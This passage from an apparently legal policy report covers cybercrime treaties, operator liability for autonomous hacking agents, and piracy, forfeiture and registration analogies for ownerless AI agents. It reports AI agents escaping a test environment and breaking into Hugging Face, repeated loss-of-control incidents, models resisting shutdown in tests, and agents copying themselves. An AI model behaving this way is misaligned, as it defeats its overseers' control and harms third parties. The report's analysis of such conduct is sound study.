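| International payment messages, 2004 to 2014 | Payments from abroad fall by up to 10% |
| Bank inflows, 2010 to 2015 | Cross-border bank liabilities fall by about 16% |
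| Capital inflows, analysed with machine learning | Inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP |

These effects are large. For a country with an economy of 20 billion dollars, 7.6% of GDP is about 1.5 billion dollars. But countries are listed because they have weak institutions, so investors may already have been leaving. Some of the missing money may also be criminal money that the FATF wanted to keep out.

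In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) repeated earlier analyses that appeared to confirm the market explanation, and they questioned whether investors drive the results. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), which covers listings from 2000 to 2019, describes the older evidence of economic harm as largely anecdotal. It also notes that governments have used the prospect of such harm to weaken domestic opposition to new laws. If so, listing could change laws even when markets barely react, because legislators expect economic harm.

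The harm falls mostly on developing countries, which make up most of the grey list. A foreign bank that earns little from a small economy may close its accounts there to avoid the extra checks, which can make it harder for families to receive money from relatives abroad. Maslen adds that listing may affect international aid. Officials who could be investigating serious crime may also spend their time on the action plan. In October 2024 the FATF responded to some of these concerns by prioritizing countries with larger financial sectors and giving the least developed countries more time to improve.

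Critics also doubt that the FATF treats all countries alike. GCSP warns that member governments are increasingly letting their own interests influence which countries are listed. A similar list of countries with weak controls on AI could draw the same complaint, since the governments with the most influence over it would probably be those with the largest AI industries.

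## Prosecuting people who commit crimes with AI

A country that suffers an AI-assisted attack may have a claim against another government, but it will usually also want to prosecute the attacker. This is easiest when a human offender used AI as a tool. Two treaties require their parties to punish computer crimes and help one another investigate them. Neither contains a special offence for AI. As Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, the newer treaty is technologically neutral, so its parties must punish a break-in at a hospital's computers whatever software the intruder uses.

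### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that AI agents use to break into computer systems. Developers built it for red teaming, in which security testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Criminals now combine it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models that they buy from illegal resellers.

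The agents' attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, scale, persistence and cost, but the NCSC did not report any new kind of attack. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools did only what a typical attacker could already do. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but will not change their goals.

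It is less clear how much the total number of attacks has risen. In early November the head of the NCSC warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of vulnerabilities software companies were finding. Some of the rise since September may therefore come from criminals using AI for attacks they would once have carried out by hand. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

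Easier attacks are a problem for the police even when the techniques are not new. One person can now attack victims in many countries in the same week, and each investigation may need evidence from abroad.

### What the two treaties require

The older treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, which countries outside Europe can also join. The newer one is the UN Convention against Cybercrime. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The final text, in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), repeats much of the Budapest Convention almost word for word.

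| Subject | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Offences that parties must enact | Hacking, interception, damaging data or systems, misuse of hacking tools, forgery, fraud, child abuse material, copyright infringement | The same except copyright, plus grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
| Jurisdiction that parties must establish | Their territory, ships, aircraft and nationals, though they may opt out of all but territory | Their territory, ships and aircraft |
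| Further jurisdiction | Whatever a party's own law provides | Optional for crimes by or against nationals, crimes against the state, and suspects who are present and whom it does not extradite |
| When a party must prosecute instead of extraditing | It refuses extradition because the suspect is its national or because it claims jurisdiction itself | It refuses solely because the suspect is its national |
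| Preserving data for another party | At least 60 days | At least 60 days |
| Contact point | Available at all hours | Available at all hours, and able to help with data needed to avert a danger to life |

Neither treaty creates full universal jurisdiction or relaxes the ordinary rule against arrests abroad, which Article 5 of the UN convention expressly preserves. The UN convention comes closer to universal jurisdiction, because it lets a party give its courts power over any suspect on its territory whom it does not extradite, even if the crime had no link to that party. The Torture Convention requires its parties to do this.

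The duty to prosecute is also narrower than the general prosecute-or-extradite clause. It applies only if the country seeking extradition asks for a prosecution, whereas a party to the Torture Convention must act even without a request. It also depends on the reason for refusing extradition. If Finland refused to extradite a foreign hacker because of prison conditions in the requesting country, as it did with the Russian fighter wanted by Ukraine, neither treaty would normally oblige it to try him.

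The rules on evidence are probably more useful from day to day. Companies often delete their logs after a few weeks, so investigators need the data saved before they finish the paperwork to obtain it. Each party must be able to order a person or company to preserve specific stored data for up to 90 days. It must also do this for another party, usually even if the suspected act is not a crime under its own law. The foreign police do not get the data yet. They have at least 60 days to formally request it, and the data must be kept until the other government decides on the request.

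The contact points exist to start this process quickly. Every party must have trained staff available day and night who can arrange preservation, give legal information and help locate suspects.

### Which states have joined

The Budapest Convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports that Russia was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed, because its representatives concluded that one article infringed its sovereignty. A former official of the convention's committee calls this a misreading.

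Russia instead proposed a UN treaty. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the resulting convention by 4 December 2026, including Australia, Canada, Britain and two-thirds of EU members. Russia and China have also signed, but the United States has not. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and only three countries have ratified it so far. Soon after the Hanoi signing ceremony, Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, predicted that reaching 40 should not take long, which now looks optimistic.

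The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows that all three opted out of the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. If other governments do the same, few countries will be able to sue another for failing to prosecute, the way Belgium sued Senegal.

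Even governments that already work together can be slow to accept new duties. In June 2026, only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia were parties to the Budapest Convention's protocol on electronic evidence. Another 48 had signed it but had not become parties.

### One attack across four states

Suppose Portuguese police identify the criminal who rented the server in Uruguay and used an AI agent to attack hospitals in Portugal. He is a Russian citizen living in Russia, with no connection to its government. The agent used an American company's model, which he accessed through a stolen account.

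| State | Link to the attack | May its law cover the attack? | What its police may seize | Treaty position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Victims | Yes | The hospitals' logs | Party to Budapest; signed the UN convention |
| Uruguay | Rented server | Yes, because the agent ran there | The server | Invited to join Budapest; signed the UN convention |
| United States | Model provider | Yes for the stolen account, less clearly for the hospitals | Account records and any saved instructions to the agent | Party to Budapest; has not signed the UN convention |
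| Russia | Offender | Yes | His computer, and they may arrest him | Outside Budapest; signed the UN convention |

All four states could make the attack a crime under their own laws, but none can collect all the evidence alone. Portugal's best chance of getting evidence from abroad is through the United States. The Portuguese contact point can call its American counterpart even at night, and the United States must then have the company preserve its records while Portugal prepares a formal request.

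Portugal might also try to get the customer's details from the company directly. The Budapest Convention requires each party to let its authorities demand such details from a "service provider" that offers services in its territory. The definition covers businesses that let their users communicate by computer, or that handle data for such businesses, and it is unclear whether selling access to an AI model counts. If the offender had instead run an open-weight model on the rented server, there might be no American records to ask for.

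Uruguay is less certain to help. It has not yet joined the Budapest Convention and the UN convention is not in force, so neither treaty requires it to respond to urgent requests at any hour or preserve the server's logs. It could still cooperate voluntarily or under another agreement, and tolerating the attack might make it responsible to Portugal. But if the hosting company deletes the logs before Uruguay acts, the investigators may lose their best evidence of what the agent did. Uruguay could take on both duties by joining the Budapest Convention, and its invitation to join is open until February 2028.

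The case is most likely to stop in Russia. Portugal can charge the man, but its police cannot arrest him there, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Neither treaty currently obliges Russia to try him, so he is safe while he stays there. If he travelled to Spain, for example, Spanish police could arrest him and Spain could extradite him to Portugal.

The UN convention would change this somewhat if it were in force for both Russia and Portugal. If Russia refused extradition only because the man was its citizen, it would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors at Portugal's request. The prosecutors could still drop the case, as under the Torture Convention. Russia could also refuse to share evidence if it thought that sharing it would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. But ignoring the request to submit the case would breach the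 treaty, which could entitle Portugal to take countermeasures.

Russia's government planned to submit the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations whose content was not yet known in August.

### When the agent chooses the victims

Both treaties define their main offences as acts that a person commits "intentionally". The UN convention leaves the exact description of each offence and the available defences to national law. Countries may therefore disagree about whether a person who releases an agent and lets it choose its own targets has committed an offence.

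| What the operator did | Did he intend illegal access? |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to encrypt a named hospital's records | Yes |
| Told it to break into any company with weak security and demand payment | Almost certainly, though he chose no particular company |
| Told it to make money, knowing that it had hacked companies on earlier runs | Depends on how sure he was that it would do so again, and on national law |
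| Told it to make money, with no reason to expect hacking | Probably not |

The first operator is no different from someone who uses ordinary hacking software. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) argues that an AI system is simply an instrument, so the person who uses it commits the crime directly. The paper is about war crimes and other international crimes, where the rules on intent are often stricter, but its reasoning applies equally well to hacking.

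The second operator should not escape liability just because he let the agent choose the victim. The treaties define illegal access as intentionally entering a computer system without right, and they do not require the offender to know whose system it is. An old precedent is the case of Robert Morris, an American student who in 1988 released a program that spread itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but did not have to prove he intended the damage.

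The third operator is the difficult case. Coco describes a proposal to infer intent when a user is "practically" or "virtually" certain of the unlawful result. An operator whose agent had hacked a company on every previous run might meet that test. If the agent had done so once in ten runs, he would probably only be reckless, meaning that he foresaw a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead anyway. German law can treat accepting such a risk as a form of intent, but other legal systems distinguish intent from recklessness differently.

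Neither treaty requires its parties to punish reckless hacking. A country could comply with both treaties and still have no suitable offence to charge the third operator with. Some countries will have even narrower laws. Azerbaijan, for example, has declared that it will punish illegal access only if the offender breaches security measures to obtain data, or has some other dishonest or criminal intent.

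An operator may also become liable later, according to Coco, if he realises that the system is causing unlawful harm, has a legal duty to stop it and deliberately does nothing. This would help prosecute someone who watches his agent break into companies and leaves it running, provided that national law gives him such a duty.

Coco expects many international crimes to go unprosecuted because it is hard to prove what users knew. Knowledge may be easier to prove in cybercrime cases, because the operator normally has to give the agent written instructions, which may survive on a server. But criminals can keep the instructions vague, or run an open-weight model themselves and delete the records.

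The treaties also cover some people who supply attackers. Parties must normally punish the sale of stolen passwords or other access credentials if the seller intends buyers to use them for hacking. That could include someone who resells stolen access to a commercial AI model, since using the account is unauthorised access to the provider's system. The rule on hacking programs covers only programs designed or adapted primarily for crime, and it exempts authorised security testing. A company that sells a general-purpose model is therefore unlikely to be guilty under this rule just because a customer misuses the model.

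Under the Council of Europe's treaty, a company must also face liability if poor supervision by its managers allowed someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. That person must be human, so the rule does not apply if an AI agent alone caused the harm and nobody had the necessary intent.

### Human rights and the UN convention

Much of the criticism of the UN convention concerns surveillance. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence extend beyond cybercrime to any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Anjum and Abdalla warn of direct consequences for privacy, freedom of expression and due process.

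Suppose a country punishes insulting its president with five years in prison and asks another party to the convention for a critic's private messages. The other government may refuse if the insult is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request aims to punish political opinions. The convention does not require it to refuse, though human rights treaties may. Critics are in the most danger when both governments punish criticism.

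Defenders reply that the convention requires its parties to respect human rights law and to use their investigative powers proportionately. Meduza compares it with a Russian law that makes telecom operators store all their users' messages for six months, whereas the convention only requires parties to help with individual requests. Defenders also point out that governments can work together to repress critics without a treaty, but a treaty gives them established channels and makes their requests look more legitimate.

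The Budapest Convention has similar weaknesses. It covers electronic evidence of any crime, not just serious ones, and also leaves most safeguards to national law, though it gives countries a broader right to refuse help with political offences. The main difference is that the UN convention is meant for every country, while joining the Budapest Convention requires the unanimous consent of its existing parties unless a country belongs to the Council of Europe or helped negotiate it.

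That openness is also the best argument for the UN convention, because a treaty among governments that trust one another does little about offenders who live elsewhere. Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) reports that countries were promised at the Hanoi ceremony that none would be defenceless against cybercrime, whatever its level of development. In *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, Agusman and Rosandry (2026) urge their country to ratify before criminal syndicates outpace the law. But some of the states most likely to shelter hackers are also those whose requests for evidence deserve the most suspicion.

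Governments are already discussing a protocol that would add more offences. China proposes to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. It also suggests holding companies liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services when they "should have known" that criminals were using them. Russia's draft covers extremism, content about history and the criminal use of AI, and would extend electronic surveillance and undercover operations. Governments could easily use offences this broad against journalists and political opponents. China's false-information offence would also not settle whether an operator who recklessly releases a hacking agent is guilty.

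The EU wants evidence of a gap before it agrees to any new offence. Britain would also ask whether other treaties already cover the problem, and New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new obligations. Their caution is reasonable, but the treatment of reckless operators may be one such gap. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate the protocol.

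## Whether the law can treat an ownerless AI agent like a pirate or a stateless ship

The cybercrime treaties help governments find and try the person behind an attack, so they are little use against an AI agent that has no operator to charge. Piracy law looks more promising, since it lets any state act against offenders no government is responsible for. But an agent would have to fit the definition of piracy, and the reasons for the rule would have to apply to software.

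### The elements of piracy

The definition of piracy requires people on board the pirate ship and in control of it, and an ownerless agent running on a server has nobody in either role. The nearest case would be an agent that took over an unmanned cargo ship and rammed another vessel on the high seas. The International Law Commission's draft articles allow for autonomous ships, but even under them someone would still have to commit the piracy.

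The requirement of "private ends" is easier to meet. Piracy does not require greed, so it does not matter that a court would not recognise greed in an agent that drains bank accounts to pay for its servers. Justice Story wrote in *The Malek Adhel*, an 1844 American case quoted in Rho's *Blackbeards of the Twenty-First Century* (2007), that destroying an innocent merchant ship out of a "lawless appetite for mischief" was as piratical as plundering it. If Kontorovich is right that "private" means without a state's permission, an agent that no state has authorised meets the requirement whatever its goal.

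It may be hard to know that no state has authorised an AI agent. A privateer would show his licence because it could save him from hanging, but a government that releases a hacking agent has every reason to hide the connection. Schnader (2019), in *Mal-Who?*, argues that such a government would probably escape responsibility as well. The legal tests depend on evidence that the state controlled the attacker, and an agent that needs no instructions leaves no orders to find. If states treated every agent of unknown origin as a pirate, they would sometimes treat another government's operation as a private crime.

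Punishment is a more basic problem. States used to hang pirates and now imprison them, but they can do neither to an AI agent. An agent also has no legal personality, so it cannot stand trial or owe a fine. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, the law typically holds developers, deployers or operators liable instead, which does not help if none of them exists or can be found.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that penalties could still change an AI agent's behaviour, even if it is not conscious, because capable agents adjust to whatever helps or hinders their goals. They cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when researchers told them that no other copy existed. If newer models behave the same way, deleting one copy of an agent would be a weak deterrent while others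 were still running.

The analogy between ownerless AI agents and pirates is strongest on diplomatic grounds. States could accept universal jurisdiction over pirates partly because no government would defend them, and no government is likely to defend an ownerless agent either. But the agent normally runs on a server in some state's territory, and that state may object strongly if foreign officials interfere with the server.

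### Cyberspace as the high seas

Some lawyers have tried to avoid this objection by treating cyberspace as a place of its own. Rho argued that cyberspace should count as the modern high seas, because piracy and cybercrime are both defined by where they happen. Rho's article was about whether foreign victims could sue in American courts under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that covers certain violations of international law.

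Rho distinguishes two meanings of "cyberspace": the cables, chips and computers that make up the internet, and the intangible world that people create by using them. The first, technical meaning is precise, but almost all the computers are on some state's soil. Even a server on a ship would be under the authority of the flag state, and one on a satellite under that of the state that registered it. The second meaning is easier to imagine as a place outside all territory, but Rho finds it too vague to define an international offence. The analogy needs a place that is both clearly defined and outside every state's authority, and neither meaning describes one.

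Kontorovich identified six features of piracy that justified universal jurisdiction. Rho tested cybercrime against them in 2007, and they can also be applied to ownerless agents.

| Feature of piracy | Do ownerless AI agents share it? |
|---|---|
| All nations condemned it | Partly: many states punish hacking, but the offences assume a human offender |
| It had a narrow, accepted definition | No |
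| All nations punished it the same way, by death | No: there is nobody to punish |
| The offender had given up his state's protection | Yes, in effect, because the agent has no state |
| It happened where ordinary policing was difficult | Partly: each state can police its own servers, but cooperation is slow |
| Indiscriminate attacks harmed many nations | Potentially, if the agent spreads |

Rho concluded that some forms of cybercrime might qualify as international offences but cybercrime as a whole did not. One obstacle was that countries punished similar acts differently. The American who created the Melissa virus went to prison for 20 months, while the Filipino who wrote the similar "I Love You" virus went free because his country had no law against computer crime. The Philippines has since joined the Budapest Convention, and national laws are now more alike. But neither cybercrime treaty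 gives states the right to act on one another's territory.

Schnader goes further and proposes that any state should be allowed to destroy an AI agent by remote means if it is unregistered and nobody can attribute it to a person or state. He has in mind a program spread across many computers that carries out attacks on its own and leaves no trail to its maker. Its data and computing could move between countries within seconds, so no single state would have jurisdiction for long. He calls this power close to universal jurisdiction, though its purpose is "not necessarily to prosecute". A state could erase or disrupt the agent's code but could not destroy computers in another country.

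This avoids having to find a defendant and would be much faster than a trial. It might also reduce the free-rider problem that discourages piracy trials, because a country under attack has its own reason to stop the agent and would not have to pay for years of imprisonment.

The legal basis is weaker. Schnader relies on the idea that cyberspace is a "global commons" outside every nation's territory, yet he concedes in a footnote that the comparison with the high seas "fails in many ways". If American officials delete a program from a server in Brazil, they are exercising power in Brazil even if they leave the hardware intact, and without Brazil's consent they would probably breach the rule in the *Lotus* case. Schnader thinks states are unlikely to reach the agreement needed to allow this.

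Even with an agreement, mistakes could be serious. A navy that seizes an innocent ship owes compensation to the ship's flag state, but Schnader's proposal has no equivalent for a hospital that loses its records because it shared a server with an agent. How long investigators must search before they decide that an agent is unattributable also matters, because a government that deletes the agent after one day may destroy evidence that would have identified its owner on the third. Before deleting an agent, a government should at least have to save a copy of it and the server's logs.

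### Taking the ship instead of the pirate

A warship may also board a ship reasonably suspected of being stateless, whether or not anyone on board is a pirate. The convention does not expressly allow seizing such a ship, but the United States prosecutes drug smugglers it catches on stateless vessels.

These powers also apply only at sea, so they would not let a state search a foreign server. But a state does not need a special rule to inspect servers on its own territory. It could require agents operating there to be registered and give its police power to suspend any that are not. The useful part of the comparison is therefore the idea that an unregistered vessel has less protection, which each state could apply to agents in its own law.

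American courts also developed a way to confiscate a ship without convicting anyone. In *The Palmyra* (1827), the claimants of a captured privateer argued that the government could not take it until a court had convicted someone of piracy. The Supreme Court held that the offence attached primarily to the ship, so the case against the ship could go ahead without a conviction.

In *The Malek Adhel*, the captain attacked several vessels in the Atlantic without the knowledge of the ship's owners in New York. The Court still upheld the forfeiture of the ship because it saw no other adequate way to suppress such attacks or compensate the victims. It let the owners keep the cargo.

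Leibo and colleagues propose treating ownerless AI the way courts treat ships whose owners are out of reach. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or order the "arrest" of its software.

Forfeiture is a better model than piracy because it does not need a human defendant. However, the alleged attackers in both American cases were people. The Court did not require a conviction, but it was still ruling on human acts, under a statute that Congress had passed against piracy. A modern court would need a statute that allows forfeiture when an agent causes harm that no person intended.

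| Action against a ship | Equivalent for an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registering it under a flag | Registering the agent and giving it a digital credential | Criminals will not register |
| Boarding it to check its papers | Banks, websites and hosting companies check the credential | Some would rather not ask |
| Arresting it in port | Freezing its accounts and suspending its server | Another copy may keep running |
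| Selling it to pay the victims | Confiscating its money and prepaid computing time | It may have little money, or money nobody can reach |

The ruling on the cargo suggests a sensible limit. A hosting company that unknowingly rented a server to an agent should keep the machine, and its other customers should keep their data.

### Registration in place of a flag

Other states can identify the government responsible for a ship by its flag. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a record linking it to a person or organisation. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh observed in 2025 that the infrastructure for this was missing. They described two possible models, one in which a human is legally responsible for each agent and one in which the agent has legal personality and enough assets to pay claims.

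Jordi Weinstock, who compared ownerless agents to wolves, suggests in the Harvard interview that agents could carry the equivalent of a dog collar to identify their owners. A bank's website might turn away any agent without an identified owner, while a shop might let such an agent browse but not buy. Weinstock developed the comparison with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Josh Joseph. The three classify agents by how dangerous they are and by whether someone is responsible for them.

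| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible owner | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot that offered a discount the airline refused to honour | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Including danger in the classification is useful because requiring every agent to be registered would heavily burden people who use agents for trivial tasks. A state could start by requiring registration only for agents that handle money or control important equipment. But an agent can move between categories without any change to its code. For example, a harmless shopping assistant could become dangerous if its owner gives it access to a bank account.

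Arbel and colleagues propose a more detailed plan, in which humans own an "algorithmic corporation" that AI agents run. The company could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and the cryptographic keys that its agents use to prove their identity. Anyone dealing with an agent could check its credential in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. The registry could also show the limits of the agent's authority, such as a maximum purchase of $10,000.

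They do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never had the chance to check the vehicle's credentials. A money launderer may prefer a partner that nobody can identify, and an ordinary business may avoid asking questions that might lose it a sale. They would therefore eventually require registration for agents that take significant actions and require businesses to check it, with penalties for breaking either rule. Banks already have a similar duty to identify their customers.

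Registration would not necessarily keep a human in charge. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes how two people might form a partnership under American law, adopt an agreement requiring the partnership to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. It is uncertain whether the business would survive without members. If it did, the agent could be validly registered without any human owner. That would be worse than an ordinary flag of convenience, where the ship at least has an owner. Arbel and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring identifiable human owners.

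Leibo and colleagues doubt that such a requirement is enough, because owners can die or hide behind anonymous companies. The legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes that a responsible human should always be identifiable. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) calls this a substantial advance for current systems but argues that it may not be enough for more autonomous ones, which may need a form of legal personality.

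A registry could answer the objection about death fairly simply, by making owners renew each registration every year and suspending any agent whose registration lapsed. That would catch most of the forgotten agents that Weinstock calls strays, as long as the companies hosting them checked the registry.

Some of the groundwork for holding owners responsible exists. Under a framework for AI agents that Singapore published in January 2026, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026). But the framework does not identify the organisation behind an agent found on a foreign server with nothing to show who owns it.

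### Which copy is the agent?

An AI agent is harder for a court to identify than a ship it arrests. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030, in which a man accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, the others deny responsibility, and no company recognises the agent that approved the change.

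Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identity, which links an agent's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another so that a penalty affects the right one. They compare the problem of thick identity to identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what the other does. Punishing the blamed twin will not deter the guilty one if she does not care about her sister, and punishing only one twin may not deter them if they share all their goals.

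Copies of an AI agent could count as one agent or as several. They may start with the same parameters but receive different instructions and build up different memories, until they are working against each other. But agents built on different companies' models may cooperate so closely that it makes sense to treat them as one. Their behaviour is not enough to decide whether they are one agent, because two agents can act alike while pursuing different goals.

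A court order against an ownerless agent would be difficult to write. If the order covered every copy of an open-weight model, it would affect thousands of people who use it lawfully. If it covered only the program on one server, the agent could restart from a backup an hour later. The most practical order would probably identify the agent by its saved instructions and memory, its accounts and the keys that control them, because these distinguish it from other users' copies of the model.

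Arbel and colleagues largely avoid the problem by making the algorithmic corporation the legal target. If a court fines the corporation, all the agents inside it have less money, so the court does not need to know how many there are. They expect agents that control a corporation's resources to share them only with agents that have the same goals, and they expect badly run corporations to go bankrupt. Nobody has tested this economic prediction on a large scale, and it covers only agents that join the system.

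A punished agent might also copy itself and obtain a new identity. Leibo and colleagues compare this with a "phoenix company", set up to continue a failed business without its debts. They suggest that model providers could check a list of sanctioned agents before serving a customer. This could work for commercial models, but an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own server does not need a model provider.

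### Money and computing capacity

Code is easy to copy, but money and computing capacity are not. This makes them better targets for forfeiture.

Suppose an AI agent whose owner died two years ago runs a fake ticket shop from a rented server in Brazil and has cheated hundreds of Canadians. It has 50,000 dollars in its dead owner's account with a Swiss payment company and 30,000 dollars in a cryptocurrency wallet. A backup of the agent is in Kenya.

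| Target | What a state could do | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss account | Switzerland freezes it | Canada must first trace the account and ask |
| Brazilian server | Brazil orders the hosting company to suspend it | Investigators need a copy before the data disappear |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | States order exchanges to block payments from it | Perhaps nobody but the agent has access to the keys |
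| Kenyan backup | Kenya orders its removal | Nobody may know that it exists |

None of this requires universal jurisdiction, because each government acts only on its own territory. Somebody also has a claim to the Swiss money, because a dead person's property normally passes to their heirs, or to the state if there are none. That claimant may have a reason to shut the agent down.

If all the known targets were seized except the wallet, the Canadians could share 50,000 dollars, but the backup might start again with the remaining 30,000, in which case forfeiture would not have stopped the agent. To make sure there is something to seize, Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have a deposit or insurance. They take the idea from Roman law, under which a slave could trade with a separate fund and the owner's liability was limited to the value of that fund. The requirement would help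 victims of registered agents, but an agent that avoids registration is unlikely to leave a deposit.

Arbel and colleagues think that cutting unregistered agents off from banks and computing capacity would contain most of the danger. They compare a stolen model that nobody is running to DNA in a test tube. An unregistered agent would have trouble buying computing capacity because sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

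The argument is persuasive if agents have to pay for what they need, but much weaker if they can take it from other people's computers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents did this, misusing third parties' resources in the weeks before they attacked another company in July 2026. Better computer security may therefore matter as much as a registry.

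### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

The agents were never ownerless, although many people described them as "rogue". OpenAI had built the models and was running the test, and it publicly acknowledged the incident on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. He argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

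Bonta's case does not depend on giving the agents any legal status. He says OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance under state law, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a judge to make the company change those practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

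Before California sued, eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* included several law professors' views on who might be responsible. Gabriel Weil said that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an agent differently. Ryan Calo thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed because prosecutors would have to show the company was at least reckless. A civil claim for negligence looked more promising. OpenAI might argue that nothing like this had happened before, but Calo warned that later defendants would not have that excuse.

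The intrusion also shows a risk in Schnader's proposal. A foreign government that found the agents on the second day might have concluded that they were unregistered and that nobody could attribute them to anyone. Erasing the agents and their records could then have made it harder to prove what OpenAI's agents had done.

### Evidence of agents without an operator

There is good evidence that agents can escape their operators' control. Bonta says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But each of those agents had an operator, and the number does not show how serious the incidents were or how long they lasted.

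There is much less evidence of agents with no operator at all. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), Sourbut separated the events people call "rogue AI" into four types. Agents had already broken into other systems and out of their own test environments, but full escape and infiltration of an organisation from inside were still hypothetical. In *Rogue AI* (2026), Furze reviewed that year's incidents, including a swarm of open-source agents that took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific region, and argued that none of them really involved a rogue AI.

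Weinstock takes the possibility of wolves more seriously, and he says agents have already stolen from cryptocurrency wallets without human direction. But an agent can steal without direction while somebody still pays for its server. To show that an agent has no operator, investigators would have to rule out a hidden one, which is much harder than failing to find one. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that no such agents exist, especially while there is no general registry to check them against.

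## What a duty on every state to control AI would have to contain

Registration and forfeiture could help against ownerless AI agents, but only in countries that have adopted them, and an agent could move to a server in a country that has not. Closing that gap would require a treaty that every state joined or a binding order from the Security Council. Resolution 1540 is the obvious model for an order, because it already makes every state control what private people do with dangerous technology.

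### What Resolution 1540 already covers

Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whatever tools someone uses to obtain them. Someone who makes sarin with advice from an AI model commits the same crime as someone who learned from a textbook. According to Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, the UN Secretary-General took a similar view in 2025, saying that AI must not help anyone develop chemical or biological weapons and that existing non-proliferation duties still apply.

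| Case | Does Resolution 1540 apply? |
|---|---|
| A man plans a chemical weapon with an AI model and buys the ingredients | Yes |
| A company writes software to steer a drone built to spread anthrax | Probably, as part of a means of delivery |
| A laboratory publishes a model that can design dangerous viruses | Unclear |
| A criminal's AI agent shuts down hospitals | No |
| An ownerless agent orders the ingredients of a nerve agent | The controls on the seller apply, but the prohibition may not cover the agent |

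Scholars disagree about whether the drone software is a "means of delivery". Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an AI system is one if it is autonomous and designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nicolini answers that AI improves delivery systems but is not itself a delivery system. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the resolution covers "unmanned systems" specially designed to deliver these weapons, and the software inside an anthrax drone is part of the drone. A navigation program that works in any drone would fall outside the definition.

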